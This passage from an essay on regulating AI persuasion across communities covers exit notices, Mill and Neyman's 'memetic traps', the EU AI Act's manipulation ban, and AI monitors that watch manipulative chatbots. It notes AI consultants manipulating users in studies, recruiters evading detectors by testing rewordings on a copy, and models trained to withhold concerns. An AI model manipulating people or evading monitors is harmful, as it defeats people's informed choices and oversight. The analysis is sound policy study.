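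The notice should arrive before the first commitment that is hard to undo, such as a marriage, a vow or a large debt. Ben-Porath describes Teresa, a member of the same sect as Franky, who had a baby at 17, apparently fathered by a relative twice her age, so a notice on her eighteenth birthday would have come too late. Young children could learn that other communities exist and whom to approach if an adult is hurting them. Details about sexual freedom could wait until their mid-teens. This would not fully satisfy Nozick's objecting parents, but they and the guarantor would mostly be arguing about the right age.

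All this fits on a page or two, plus a list of communities that people can look up. A village could block every foreign film, sermon and AI recruiter and still let the notice through, so the right of exit conflicts with inbound filters much less than it first appears. Most people who receive the notice will probably stay where they are, but it still serves its purpose if the few who are unhappy know where they could go.

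Even a short notice will persuade people to some extent. Suppose 50,000 teenagers read the list each year and 2% of them choose whichever community comes first. If the capital is always first, it gains 1,000 residents a year from the order alone. If each copy instead lists 500 communities in random order, the order still sways 1,000 teenagers a year, but each community gains two of them on average.

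Choosing what to include is harder to make fair. A class that spent ten minutes on each of 500 communities would last more than 83 hours, so the teacher would have to leave most of them out or reduce them to a line. Short entries also depend heavily on which questions they answer:

| Part of the notice | A neutral-looking choice | Whom it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Which communities exist | List only those above a certain size | Old and popular communities |
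| What they require | Say whether women may own property | Liberal communities |
| What life is like | Say how many neighbours people know well | Close-knit traditional communities |
| How to reach them | Give the travel time | The nearest communities |
| Who will help | Name volunteers who have made the move | Communities that can afford recruiters |

Each community will want to write its own entry, and there are good reasons to let it. Members know their way of life best, and an outsider describing a monastery may list its prohibitions but omit why people join. But communities would soon use their best AI to write their entries as advertisements. One compromise is to have every community answer the same factual questions, have the guarantor check the answers, and then give each community the same small space for its own words. A panel drawn by lot from all the communities could write the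 questions, since a panel of liberals would ask about property but not about neighbours. Former members could also have a space, because they know what it is like to leave.

### A register or a message

The guarantor could keep this information in a public register for people to consult, or send it to them unasked. A register intrudes less, because it doesn't interrupt anyone and people who are content can ignore it. It also suits a personal right to filter, because you can refuse all recruiters and still look something up. Without a register, recruiters might be the only people willing to tell you about other communities, so to find out what your options were, you would have to risk being persuaded.

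But a register is useless to someone who doesn't know it exists. The guarantor therefore has to send everybody at least one unrequested message with the basic notice and the register's location. No community should be able to block this message on its members' behalf. An adult who has received it once could refuse further reminders. The details should stay in the register, because the more unrequested information the guarantor sends, the more it behaves like a recruiter.

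An AI that only finds entries in the register and reads them aloud would be safer than one that advises people on where they might be happy. An adviser would help those who read poorly or don't know what to look for, but Israelsen and colleagues found that none of the 20 models they tested treated every change of religion alike. If nearly everyone used the register, an adviser built into it would apply the same slight preferences to the whole world. People would certainly ask the register's AI for advice anyway, but those who want an adviser could choose their own.

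People also need to be able to consult the register without their community finding out. This may be very difficult in an enclave whose AI reads every message, or in a village where everyone can see who walks into the guarantor's office. Alexander's compulsory class helps here because every teenager has to spend an afternoon with the guarantor's representative. Going there does not mark anyone as disloyal, and a girl who wants to leave can ask her question in private while the others wait their turn.

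## Free inquiry and ideas that capture whoever considers them

A list of other communities is useful only to people who can look into a way of life and then decide against it. A girl who asks about the nearest convent has to be able to hear the answer and still choose not to become a nun. John Stuart Mill's case for free discussion depends on the same ability. If some ideas permanently convert most people who merely consider them, his advice to hear every side could be disastrous.

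### Mill on hearing the other side

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that silencing an opinion harms people whether or not the opinion is true. If it is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake. More often it is partly true, and they lose what the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is completely false, they gradually forget the reasons for their own view, and then what it means. Mill thought this had happened to most Christians of his day, who revered the saying that the poor are blessed but didn't let it affect how they lived.

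Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from their own teachers with the refutations attached. If an important truth has no opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the best arguments they can.

Mill thought that on any question whose answer isn't self-evident, 99 people in 100 are incapable of judging it. He relied on their errors being "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through experience and discussion. He also knew that persecution had often crushed true opinions, but he hoped that people would keep rediscovering a truth until it reappeared at a time when it could survive.

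Mill's argument for free discussion assumes that someone who considers an idea can still reject it, or can adopt it and later change their mind. That was a safe assumption in 1859. An idea that people could never give up would destroy their ability to correct errors, which his argument relies on. This may justify an exception for such ideas, although Mill seems to rule out exceptions for especially dangerous ideas when he insists that the arguments for free discussion must work in extreme cases or they do not work at all. Later in *On Liberty* he makes a similar exception himself, denying that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good.

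### Neyman's definition of a trap

In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, drops Mill's assumption. He imagines that humanity could soon spread to the stars and has a superintelligence that does what people want. He agrees that people should keep reflecting on their values before making any of them permanent, but he thinks there is a substantial chance that the reflection itself would go catastrophically wrong.

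His definitions rely on an imaginary benchmark, a "perfect" process of reflection in which nothing goes wrong and humanity realises its full potential. They compare a value system with the one that a given person would end up with in that process:

- It is *good* for the person if it is at least half as good.
- It is *bad* for them if it is at most 1% as good.
- It is *viral* for them if merely considering it causes them to adopt it permanently with a likelihood above 50%.
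- It is a *trap* for them if it is both viral and bad.

Considering an idea means entertaining it enough that you would have a large chance of adopting it if it were viral. This definition is slightly circular, but it seems to exclude merely learning that an idea exists, so a one-line entry in a register of communities would probably be safe.

Neyman expects traps to exist because he sees only a weak link between how viral a value system is and how good it is. A value system could, for example, tell its followers never to consider any other. People today often break such rules out of curiosity or weakness, but he worries that sophisticated mind control could make them obey. A superintelligent AI could also search for viral ideas by testing them on simulated people. Humanity has explored only a tiny part of the space of possible ideas, so he would be surprised if it had already found the most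 viral ones. He accepts that defences will improve too, and doesn't claim to know which side will gain more.

The definitions leave a wide gap between good and bad. A value system 20% as good as the benchmark is not a trap, however viral it is, but a civilisation that adopted it permanently would lose 80% of the value it could have had.

### The duty to listen

People need to avoid traps, but they also need to come across a good value system at some point. Neyman thinks that finding one requires something like a duty to listen. If somebody proposes values that might be substantially better than yours, you should consider them, since otherwise you may settle on your final values too early. But if you consider everything, you will eventually consider a trap.

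Under his formal definitions, exploration succeeds if, within a billion years, a majority of people have considered a value system that is good for them, whether or not they adopted it. Trap avoidance succeeds if fewer than half of those people consider a trap.

The memo doesn't estimate how common traps are, but some invented numbers show how the two aims interact. Suppose that 1% of value systems are good and 0.5% are traps. You consider them at random and stop at the first good one or the first trap, and every trap captures you. If g is the share that are good and t the share that are traps, the chance of finding a good one first is

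P = g / (g + t)

| Screen | Good | Traps | Chance of a good one first | Average number drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 67 |
| Removes 90% of traps | 1% | 0.05% | 95% | 95 |
| Also removes half the good ones | 0.5% | 0.05% | 91% | 182 |

The last column includes value systems that the screen rejects. Even the less accurate screen in the last row does much better than no screen, although the search takes roughly twice as long as with the more accurate one. The extra time matters little to someone with a billion years to spare.

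The example also shows a weakness in the formal aims. With no screen, two-thirds of people find a good value system and stop searching before they consider a trap. Both aims are met, even though the other third are permanently trapped.

Real searches would not be random, since recruiters choose what to show you. If they made traps ten times as common among the ideas you meet, your chance of finding a good value system first would fall to 17% without a screen. The accurate screen would raise it only to 67%. The calculation also treats good value systems as interchangeable, but a screen that always rejected a certain kind of idea could keep everyone from finding it, however long they searched.

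### Screening without looking

Experts who screen ideas by reading them first could fall into the trap too. Adding judges normally makes a panel more reliable, but it makes the panel worse if each judge is more likely than not to be captured. Suppose a trap captures each judge with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, and everyone it captures sincerely recommends it. A panel of nine would approve it by majority vote about 73% of the time, and a panel of 99 about 98% of the time.

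Mill describes a human version of such a panel. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books so they could answer them, while lay people needed special permission. The arrangement made some sense because most priests who read a heretical book remained Catholics. It would have been useless against a book that converted most of its readers.

Blocking every viral idea would not work either. Neyman expects the best ideas to be viral too, at least to the extent that it is easier to convince people of true things than of false ones. A screen therefore has to separate good viral ideas from bad ones without anyone considering them.

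### Checking why a simulated mind is convinced

Neyman's most developed proposal borrows from mechanistic anomaly detection, a topic in his own field. Researchers on this topic look inside a neural network to find out whether it scored well on a task by doing the job properly or by tampering with the sensors that measure success. An AI might similarly simulate someone considering a new idea and examine the simulated brain. If the simulated person followed an argument that seemed sound to them, the idea would pass. If the idea had triggered something like a security flaw in the brain, the AI would flag it before any real person saw it.

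Nobody can simulate or interpret a human brain this well. Even if someone could, they would also need to know which reasons are good, and philosophers disagree about what separates persuasion from manipulation. One commenter on *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* doubts that anyone could list in advance the valid ways to justify a value, because the space of values is so large. Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and when it works. If so, this remedy would have to wait until that very hard problem is solved.

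Looking for anomalies is also a doubtful substitute for looking for bad reasons. People often adopt values because their friends hold them, so a conversion by social pressure might look normal, while someone persuaded by a new and brilliant moral argument might look very strange. An argument can also seem sound to the person who follows it and still be wrong.

The same technology would help attackers, probably sooner. A recruiter with a good simulation only needs to check whether the simulated person converts, which is much easier than finding out whether they converted for good reasons.

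Another reader proposes that the AI instead check whether the simulated person could still be talked out of the new values, and flag the idea if they could not. This seems more promising, because nobody has to decide which reasons or values are good, and permanence is a large part of what makes traps so dangerous. But the test would sometimes flag a good conviction, such as an unshakeable belief that slavery is wrong. The result would also depend on the persuader's skill, since a weak persuader could not talk people out of many ordinary beliefs, and a strong enough one might talk them out of anything.

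### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a friend who can't see the difference doubts that there is one. Your friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

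William MacAskill suggested to Neyman that something similar could work for values. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she has found a value system with a property they both consider essential. Bob can't tell whether this is true or she is spreading something viral. He asks for a zero-knowledge proof, which lets him check her claim without learning the details of the value system.

The property must be precise enough for a mathematical proof, and "good" is nowhere near that precise. A narrower property is easier to prove but tells Bob less. Even if Alice proves that her value system forbids torture, for example, it may still be a trap. Once Bob is satisfied with the proof, he must either consider the value system, with whatever dangers remain, or adopt it without knowing what it contains, which Mill would have strongly opposed.

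The method might work better for modest properties. A third reader suggests that you should be obliged to listen to a value system only if it tells its followers to keep listening to others. If Alice's system has explicit rules, she might be able to prove that this is one of them. The reader suspects that subtler traps would pass the test, which seems likely, since a value system could tell its followers to hear everybody out while teaching them to find every rival ridiculous.

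### Parallel trials and trade

In his other suggestion, MacAskill accepts that many attempts at reflection will fail. If humanity had 100 clever designs for the process and didn't know which ones work, it could try each one in a different part of the universe. In Neyman's example, 10% of the parts end up with good values and 90% in traps, but the parts then trade with one another, and the good values end up 90% satisfied across the whole universe.

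This is possible if the groups want different things. In a moral trade, each side gives up something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot. Suppose the trapped groups only want a certain hymn to be playing somewhere on each of their planets. They might let the others decide everything else in return for more hymns. But if they want every living person to do nothing but sing, there is hardly anything to trade.

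Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely route to a mostly great future, so the idea has some support beyond the memo. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists several ways for trade to fail. Groups may threaten to create whatever others hate most, and if they carry out some of these threats, the future could be worse than nothing. A few people may seize most of the power, or a majority may ban the trades that matter most. The list also includes memetic hazards, which trade is supposed to make survivable.

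Trading partners have to communicate, so a trap, meaning an idea that captures whoever considers it, could spread through their negotiations. Nozick's framework is a smaller parallel trial of this kind, since a trap that captures one community leaves the others free. But the others stay free only while the trap stays inside that community's borders, so Aggarwal's symmetry problem applies again.

### Whether such ideas exist

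A sceptic can reply that nobody has observed an idea that is viral in Neyman's sense. Neyman's main historical evidence is that billions of people believe in Christianity and Islam. He admits that power helped both religions spread, and asks for more research on how viral they are.

Neither Christianity nor Islam seems to come close to capturing everyone who considers it. Billions of Christians and Muslims know something about each other's faith without adopting it, although many of them have never considered it seriously. Mill observed that most followers of established creeds had inherited them, and that conversion between them had become rare.

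An idea can also spread widely while most people who consider it reject it. Suppose each believer explains a religion to 40 people in a lifetime and converts two of them. Even if nobody inherited the faith, the number of believers would double every generation and grow about a thousandfold in ten, although 95% of the people who considered it would have turned it down.

The requirement of permanence is even harder to meet. Most of the Moonie recruits Barker studied did not last two years as full-time members, and the effects of AI persuasion mostly fade within months. People caught up in chatbot delusions come closest to a counterexample, but nobody knows whether their beliefs will last.

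This is good evidence against traps today, but much weaker evidence about the future Neyman describes, in which a superintelligence designs ideas to be viral. It still affects how much to sacrifice for protection now. If there are no traps, a screen that removes half the good value systems doubles the length of the search with no benefit. Neyman notes that an idea could cause a large loss of value without being viral enough to count as a trap. Such ideas already exist, and people can still argue against them.

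### Who decides which ideas are bad

Under Neyman's definitions, an idea is bad for you if it falls far short of the values you would reach through perfect reflection. Nobody can reflect perfectly, so anyone who calls an idea a trap is guessing where that reflection would lead. Some people would go further and call whole religions or political movements traps.

Mill anticipated the argument that a government may suppress an opinion because it is harmful, without calling it false. He replied that judging an opinion "noxious" takes as much infallibility as judging it false, unless its supporters have a full opportunity to defend it. They cannot have that opportunity when the idea is suspected of capturing whoever considers it, because anyone who hears the defence might be captured.

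Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the gentlest and most enlightened ruler of his age. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve the ties holding society together. If he had known Neyman's definitions, he could have called Christianity a trap in good faith. A superintelligent guarantor would know far more than Marcus, but Mill thought people can be confident in a judgment only if others are free to contradict it. Nobody could contradict the guarantor about an idea they weren't allowed to consider.

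A guarantor that took no chances could do as much damage as a trap. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a very conservative institution could keep its values from drifting by shielding its AI systems from any input that might change those values. In the extreme case, it would prevent all reasoning that might shift its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. If a guarantor did this to everyone for fear of traps, people would keep their current values, including the bad ones.

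Mill's treatment of physical danger suggests a milder policy. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that you may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, you should warn him and let him decide. Nobody can yet be certain that an idea is a trap, so a warning is the most a guarantor could justify on these grounds. The guarantor might tell you, for example, that most simulated readers never changed their minds again. It would also have to publish the list of ideas it warns about, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had begun to flag criticism of itself.

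## The rules an authority could enforce and their costs

A guarantor could publish warnings about certain ideas, which is one of the mildest things it could do about persuasion. It could also regulate the persuaders, with rules ranging from a ban on only force and fraud to keeping whole cultures away from their neighbours. To compare seven such rules, suppose that an AI recruiter writes to all 10,000 adult residents of a neighbouring community. Two hundred reply, a slightly higher rate than campaigns got from AI texting in the 2026 midterms, and 50 decide to move after talking to it. A year later, 30 of the 50 would be glad they went and 20 would regret it. An ideal rule would stop only the 20, but nobody can identify them when they decide to move.

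| Rule | What the guarantor must observe | What it may wrongly block | Exit | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only force and fraud | Threats and false claims | Honest mistakes | Hardly restricted | Hardly restricted |
| No contact without consent | Who agreed, and who wrote | Invitations people would have welcomed | Harder for those who don't know their options | Fewer unexpected ideas |
| Disclose the AI and its sponsor | Who controls each AI | Anonymous help from people who fled | Slightly easier | Slightly better informed |
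| Ban manipulative methods | What people say in private, and its effects | Unusual or emotional honest appeals | Some honest offers never arrive | People may fear being overheard |
| Human speed and length | Timing and word counts | Long answers people want | Hardly restricted | Slower |
| Waiting period or advice | Dates of contact and of moving | Urgent or well-considered moves | Delayed | More time to check |
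| Contain expansionist cultures | A culture's aims and growth | Peaceful missionaries | Some destinations close | Whole doctrines disappear from view |

### Force, fraud and consent

Nozick's minimal state would enforce only the ban on force and fraud. Nozick says in his preface that a state may not forbid people to do things "for their own good or protection", so it could not act on the 20 future regrets unless the recruiter lied. This rule needs very little surveillance, because the guarantor can wait for a complaint.

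But people complain about a lie only if they notice it. If the recruiter makes 37 factual claims in each of the 200 conversations and a tenth of them are false, the residents will hear 740 false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones, so few of the 200 would suspect anything. It is also doubtful that the false claims amount to fraud, because fraud normally requires someone to know that a claim is false, and the recruiting community may never have checked.

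The guarantor could instead make recruiters keep transcripts and hold them liable for any false claim, intentional or not, that mattered to someone's decision. This rule would probably deter more false claims, but it would also punish small communities that use a cheap, unreliable AI to recruit in good faith.

A rule against contact without consent doesn't require the guarantor to judge what is true, only to know who has agreed to hear from recruiters. Suppose one resident in ten has signed up. If these people are typical, 5 of them will move instead of 50, and the rule will have prevented 27 good moves and 18 bad ones. The real result would be somewhat better, since restless people would sign up first. But people who have never heard of a better place don't know there is anything to sign up for, so the guarantor's own notice of alternatives would have to be exempt from the rule. People may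 also not dare to join the list if their neighbours can see it.

A weaker version lets each community send each person one message, after which that person can refuse any more. If 500 communities each sent one recruiting message a year, a person would receive more than one a day, so people would also need a way to refuse them all at once.

Neither version deals with influence that isn't addressed to anyone in particular. A novel or a billboard is not contact in the ordinary sense, and neither is a chat with a cousin whom the recruiter has coached. A guarantor that defined contact broadly enough to include them would keep out ideas that some residents want.

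### Saying who is speaking and for whom

European Union law already requires part of the disclosure rule. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design their systems so that people know when they are interacting with an AI. The article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission expects this requirement to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation (European Commission, 2026).

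A label may reduce deception, but on its own it seems to do little to weaken persuasion. In an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI and those labeled as written by a human, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

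*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found much the same for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw one, and 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards. The experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Knowing that you are talking to a machine doesn't tell you what it is trying to get you to do. The same study reports that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion, so "whom it serves" is probably the more useful half of the rule. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI that helps people make decisions, recommends that such systems reveal what outcome they are arguing for, whose objective it serves and how personal information changed their argument. For example, the recruiter would have to tell a resident that the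 neighbouring community runs it and wants her to move, and that it mentioned her sister because of something she posted. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also recommends letting people inspect and remove the personal information, but warns that disclosure alone may not protect them from personalised persuasion.

It also warns against judging such safeguards by how much people trust or like a system, because neither is a good guide to whether the system changed their decisions. A guarantor that asked the 200 residents how the conversation felt might therefore approve a recruiter that the residents liked and followed too readily.

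Disclosure is a small burden for honest recruiters, and it mostly helps people who want to investigate an offer. Dishonest recruiters may hide behind a front organisation or have volunteers read out the AI's words, so the guarantor must be able to find out who controls a recruiter. The rule is riskiest for people with a good reason to stay anonymous. For example, a woman who has fled a closed village might use an AI to tell her old friends about life outside, and naming her could endanger her family. The guarantor could keep her name confidential and let the AI disclose only that it works for a former resident.

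### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act is a working example of a ban on manipulative methods. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament's amendments led to a broader ban. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

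- Somebody markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

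Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly.

The AI recruiter clearly meets the first condition, and it could meet the second without anyone intending it to manipulate. The Commission notes that an AI may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. One of its examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, which would matter if persuasion ever became nearly irresistible.

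The condition about informed decisions is demanding too. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting your behaviour. The Commission also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. A resident who hears 37 true facts in favour of moving and none against may well not be making an informed decision. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the AI targets, but they may consider a particular individual if the messages are highly personalised.

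The recruiter would probably not break the law in most cases, because the law requires significant harm. The 30 residents who are glad they moved have suffered no obvious harm, and most of the 20 who regret it may be disappointed rather than badly hurt. The Commission suggests treating short-lived and reversible effects as less significant. A recruiter that paid for unhappy recruits to travel home could therefore quite possibly use hidden techniques on everybody without breaking the law.

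The Commission's examples of permitted systems include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. A missionary who believes he is saving souls would say the same about his own hidden techniques. To answer him, the guarantor would have to decide whether his converts' new lives are good for them. It could avoid this judgment by dropping the requirement of harm, but then the ban would also cover the smoking chatbot and security courses that train employees by sending them fake scam emails.

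Article 5 also covers harm to "another person or group of persons". If the 50 departures forced a school to close, the families who stayed might argue that they belonged to such a group. This would give a community a complaint that it doesn't have under the argument from rights. But the complaint could succeed only if the recruiter had first impaired the movers' decisions. The harms the Commission lists are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic, so losing a way of life would not clearly qualify.

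Another gap is that the Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. A believer could use a chatbot to convert a cousin, and a recruiting community might ask 5,000 members to write to two residents each. The Commission says the exemption doesn't cover people acting on behalf of an organisation in its professional capacity, but the guarantor would have to prove that the 5,000 members were doing so.

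The EU has since added two prohibitions to Article 5, neither of which covers another kind of persuasion. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that both have applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes them as bans on apps that undress people in pictures and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national authority. The Commission also expects AI companies to act on misuse they learn about, but sensibly says that their monitoring should not become general surveillance of their customers. However, people whom a recruiter has manipulated rarely complain, so a guarantor that took the ban seriously would be tempted to scan everyone's messages.

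### An accurate detector that blocks mostly honest messages

Suppose that a million messages cross the border and 1% of them, or 10,000, are manipulative. The guarantor has a detector that is right 95% of the time about both manipulative and honest messages. It blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 manipulative ones. It also blocks 5% of the 990,000 honest ones, which is 49,500. The honest share of everything it blocks is

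49,500 / (49,500 + 9,500) ≈ 84%

Honest messages are so much more common that, even with a small error rate, the detector blocks more of them than manipulative ones. A better detector helps a great deal:

| Accuracy on both kinds | Manipulative messages blocked | Honest messages blocked | Honest share of what it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
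| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 9% |

Nobody could measure a manipulation detector's accuracy without first agreeing on which messages are manipulative, and the philosophical tests give conflicting results for quite ordinary recruiters. The detector's mistakes would probably also affect some groups more than others. If it were trained mostly on one culture's idea of calm argument, it might flag far more sermons than property advertisements.

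The guarantor could have people review the 59,000 flagged messages before blocking any. At five minutes each, that would take about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. The reviewers would also read 49,500 honest private messages, which might include a daughter's letter asking her mother to join her.

Recruiters will also adapt. If the detector misses 5% of manipulative messages and each rewording has an independent chance of being missed, a recruiter who tries ten versions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The recruiter could raise that chance by first testing the messages on a copy of the detector.

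The detector blocks a much smaller proportion of honest messages among those it stops if the guarantor scans only senders it already has reason to suspect. If half of a recruiter's messages are manipulative, only 5% of the messages it blocks will be honest. A guarantor could therefore reasonably use a detector to investigate a recruiter after several complaints, but it would have much less justification for scanning everybody's mail.

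### Human speed and length

The guarantor can hold recruiters to human speed and length by checking only word counts and timing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, these limits removed AI's lead over the coached debaters, but the slowed AI still changed opinions about 70% as much as it did at full speed. People talked to it for about as many turns and found it more human, so a speed limit without disclosure might help an AI pass for a person.

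The limit also doesn't restrict the number of conversations. A human recruiter who spent 14 minutes with each of the 10,000 residents would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but a slowed AI could talk to all of them at once. To preserve something like human competition, the guarantor would also have to cap how many conversations each community holds at a time.

People who want detail lose the most from a rate limit. At the experiment's target of 51 words every 92 seconds, a 5,000-word guide to schools, rents and work would take two and a half hours to arrive. The limit should therefore apply only to live conversation. A long document may also be persuasive, but readers can't get an immediate answer to each doubt, and they can show the document to someone else before they decide.

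### Nozick's objection to waiting periods

A waiting period helps because much of a persuader's effect soon fades. Suppose nobody may join a community until three months after its AI recruiter last spoke to them. By then, perhaps 27 of the 30 residents who would be glad they moved still want to go, but only 8 of the 20 who would regret it. The share of movers who are glad they went rises from 60% to 77%. However, three people miss a move that would have suited them, and 27 who had chosen well have to wait. To enforce the rule, the guarantor needs to know only when the recruiter last spoke to a person and when that person wants to join.

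Nozick explicitly rejects such a rule. He argues that people may start any sort of community because nobody has to enter it. He rules out even small paternalistic restrictions meant to cancel out "supposed defects in people's decision processes". His examples are waiting periods and compulsory information programmes. The same objection would apply to making people take independent advice before they move.

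The objection is persuasive when the defect is the person's own. If Anna, the village teacher, tends to make big decisions in a hurry, she is entitled to do so. The objection is much weaker when the recruiter caused the defect, because the guarantor is then protecting her from something someone else did to her, as a minimal state does when it stops fraud. Nozick also bars knowingly engineered wants from his model, which gives him some reason to treat this case differently.

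But Nozick's word "supposed" still matters, because a general waiting period is useful mainly when the guarantor can't prove that the recruiter impaired Anna's judgment. With proof, the guarantor can act against the recruiter and has no need to make her wait. Without it, the waiting period delays all 50 movers, including those whose judgment nobody impaired, and Nozick's objection applies in full to that group.

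The guarantor can avoid much of the difficulty by putting the burden on recruiters. For example, it could require a community that recruits by AI to give each newcomer three months to cancel any contract and travel home at the community's expense. Nobody would have to wait, and the 20 people with regrets would have a way back. This rule would not help someone whose old job is gone or whose family won't take them back. Residents could also choose to have a waiting period before any recruiter contacts them, much as some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry. Nozick lets people bind themselves by contract, so he would have little reason to object.

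A compulsory waiting period is most dangerous for the people who most need to leave. A woman escaping a violent husband can't safely spend another three months at home. Any waiting period should apply only to joining a particular community, never to leaving one, and people who have left need somewhere neutral to stay until it ends.

### Containing expansionist cultures

Ramsahoye proposes to contain cultures with strong universalist or expansionist tendencies, so that no culture takes over the rest. This is meant to regulate cultural influence while still allowing competition. Containment works only if defences against hostile ideas are reliably better than the means of spreading them. If they are not, Ramsahoye argues, the remaining communities must exclude expansionist cultures from the arrangement, or perhaps even eliminate them.

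Under this rule, the guarantor has to judge a recruiter's letters by the beliefs of the community that sent them. It stops the letters if that community believes everyone should live as it does, but allows identical letters from a community that only needs 50 nurses. Containment would therefore treat Nozick's peaceful missionaries much like his imperialists, and it would apply to much of Christianity, Islam and liberalism.

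Punishing openly stated ambitions would also lead communities to hide them. Ramsahoye expects some expansionist cultures to accept containment in exchange for a territory of their own, but admits that they might only pretend to accept it.

The guarantor could limit growth instead, for instance by stopping any community from taking in more than 10% of the world's population. Growth is easier to observe, but a limit penalises communities for being popular. Anyone who wanted to join a full community would have to stay where they were or settle for another. A cap would also conflict directly with Ramsahoye's wish for the law to protect freedom of entry as well as exit.

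The proposal to eliminate a culture makes most sense when that culture's methods of persuasion are nearly irresistible, because it could absorb all the others before milder rules had any effect. Even then, the guarantor could probably disable the AI that does the persuading and leave the people and their beliefs alone. Eliminating a peaceful culture because of what it might persuade others to believe would be a clearer case of aggression than the persuasion itself.

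### A personal adviser for everyone

The guarantor could also help residents defend themselves without silencing anybody. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes "angels-on-the-shoulder", personal AI tools that help people make decisions they would endorse. A companion piece suggests software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, and a way to look up how reliable a speaker's past statements have been. When the recruiter wrote to Anna, her AI adviser could point out what the letter omitted about rents and how often people leave.

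A mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken block, because Anna can still read the letter. But the detection arithmetic applies to warnings too, and if 84% of them were false alarms, she would soon learn to ignore them.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) tested an arrangement of this kind with 120 people. They discussed decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to choose, with an AI consultant while a separate AI watched the chat. In two of each person's four scenarios, the consultant tried to manipulate them, for example into hiring the weaker candidate. The other two were harmless, so that people wouldn't just assume the worst. People couldn't assume the worst about recruitment either, since most offers to move will be honest.

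In *AI Watchdog* (2026), timely feedback from a monitoring AI made people less likely to comply with a manipulative chatbot, though they didn't report being more aware of the manipulation. The feedback helps protect them, but it also changes their behaviour without their fully understanding how. *AI Watchdog* calls such a monitor a second layer of persuasion and warns that somebody with other motives could use it to steer people.

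Who controls the adviser therefore matters a great deal. If Anna's village runs it, the adviser could talk her out of every offer, while the recruiting community would have an incentive to make it talk her into accepting. AI companies have interests too, and *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* raises the worry that they will train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could bias the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for.

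*AI Watchdog* recommends running the monitor on the user's own device. In its experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to manipulate and less aware of it, so anyone who collected users' conversations could work out whom to target. A community that owns all the devices in the village could still tamper with them, but the guarantor could forbid this far more easily than it could judge every message.

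Letting people choose among several advisers would stop any one supplier from steering everybody, but it would also let people choose an adviser that always agrees with them. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, lists this risk among the reasons for scepticism, along with the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise and the likelihood that many groups will falsely advertise their AI as truthful. Independent tests could show which advisers flatter or manipulate people, and Forethought suggests developing some. But somebody would have to decide what counts as good advice, and people with different values might disagree.

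Advisers are probably most useful against current AI, whose main advantage is that it can produce more material than a person can check. An AI adviser can check 37 claims in seconds. Advisers offer less protection against a recruiter that can simulate Anna together with her adviser and look for a message that gets past both.

### The guarantor's own power to persuade

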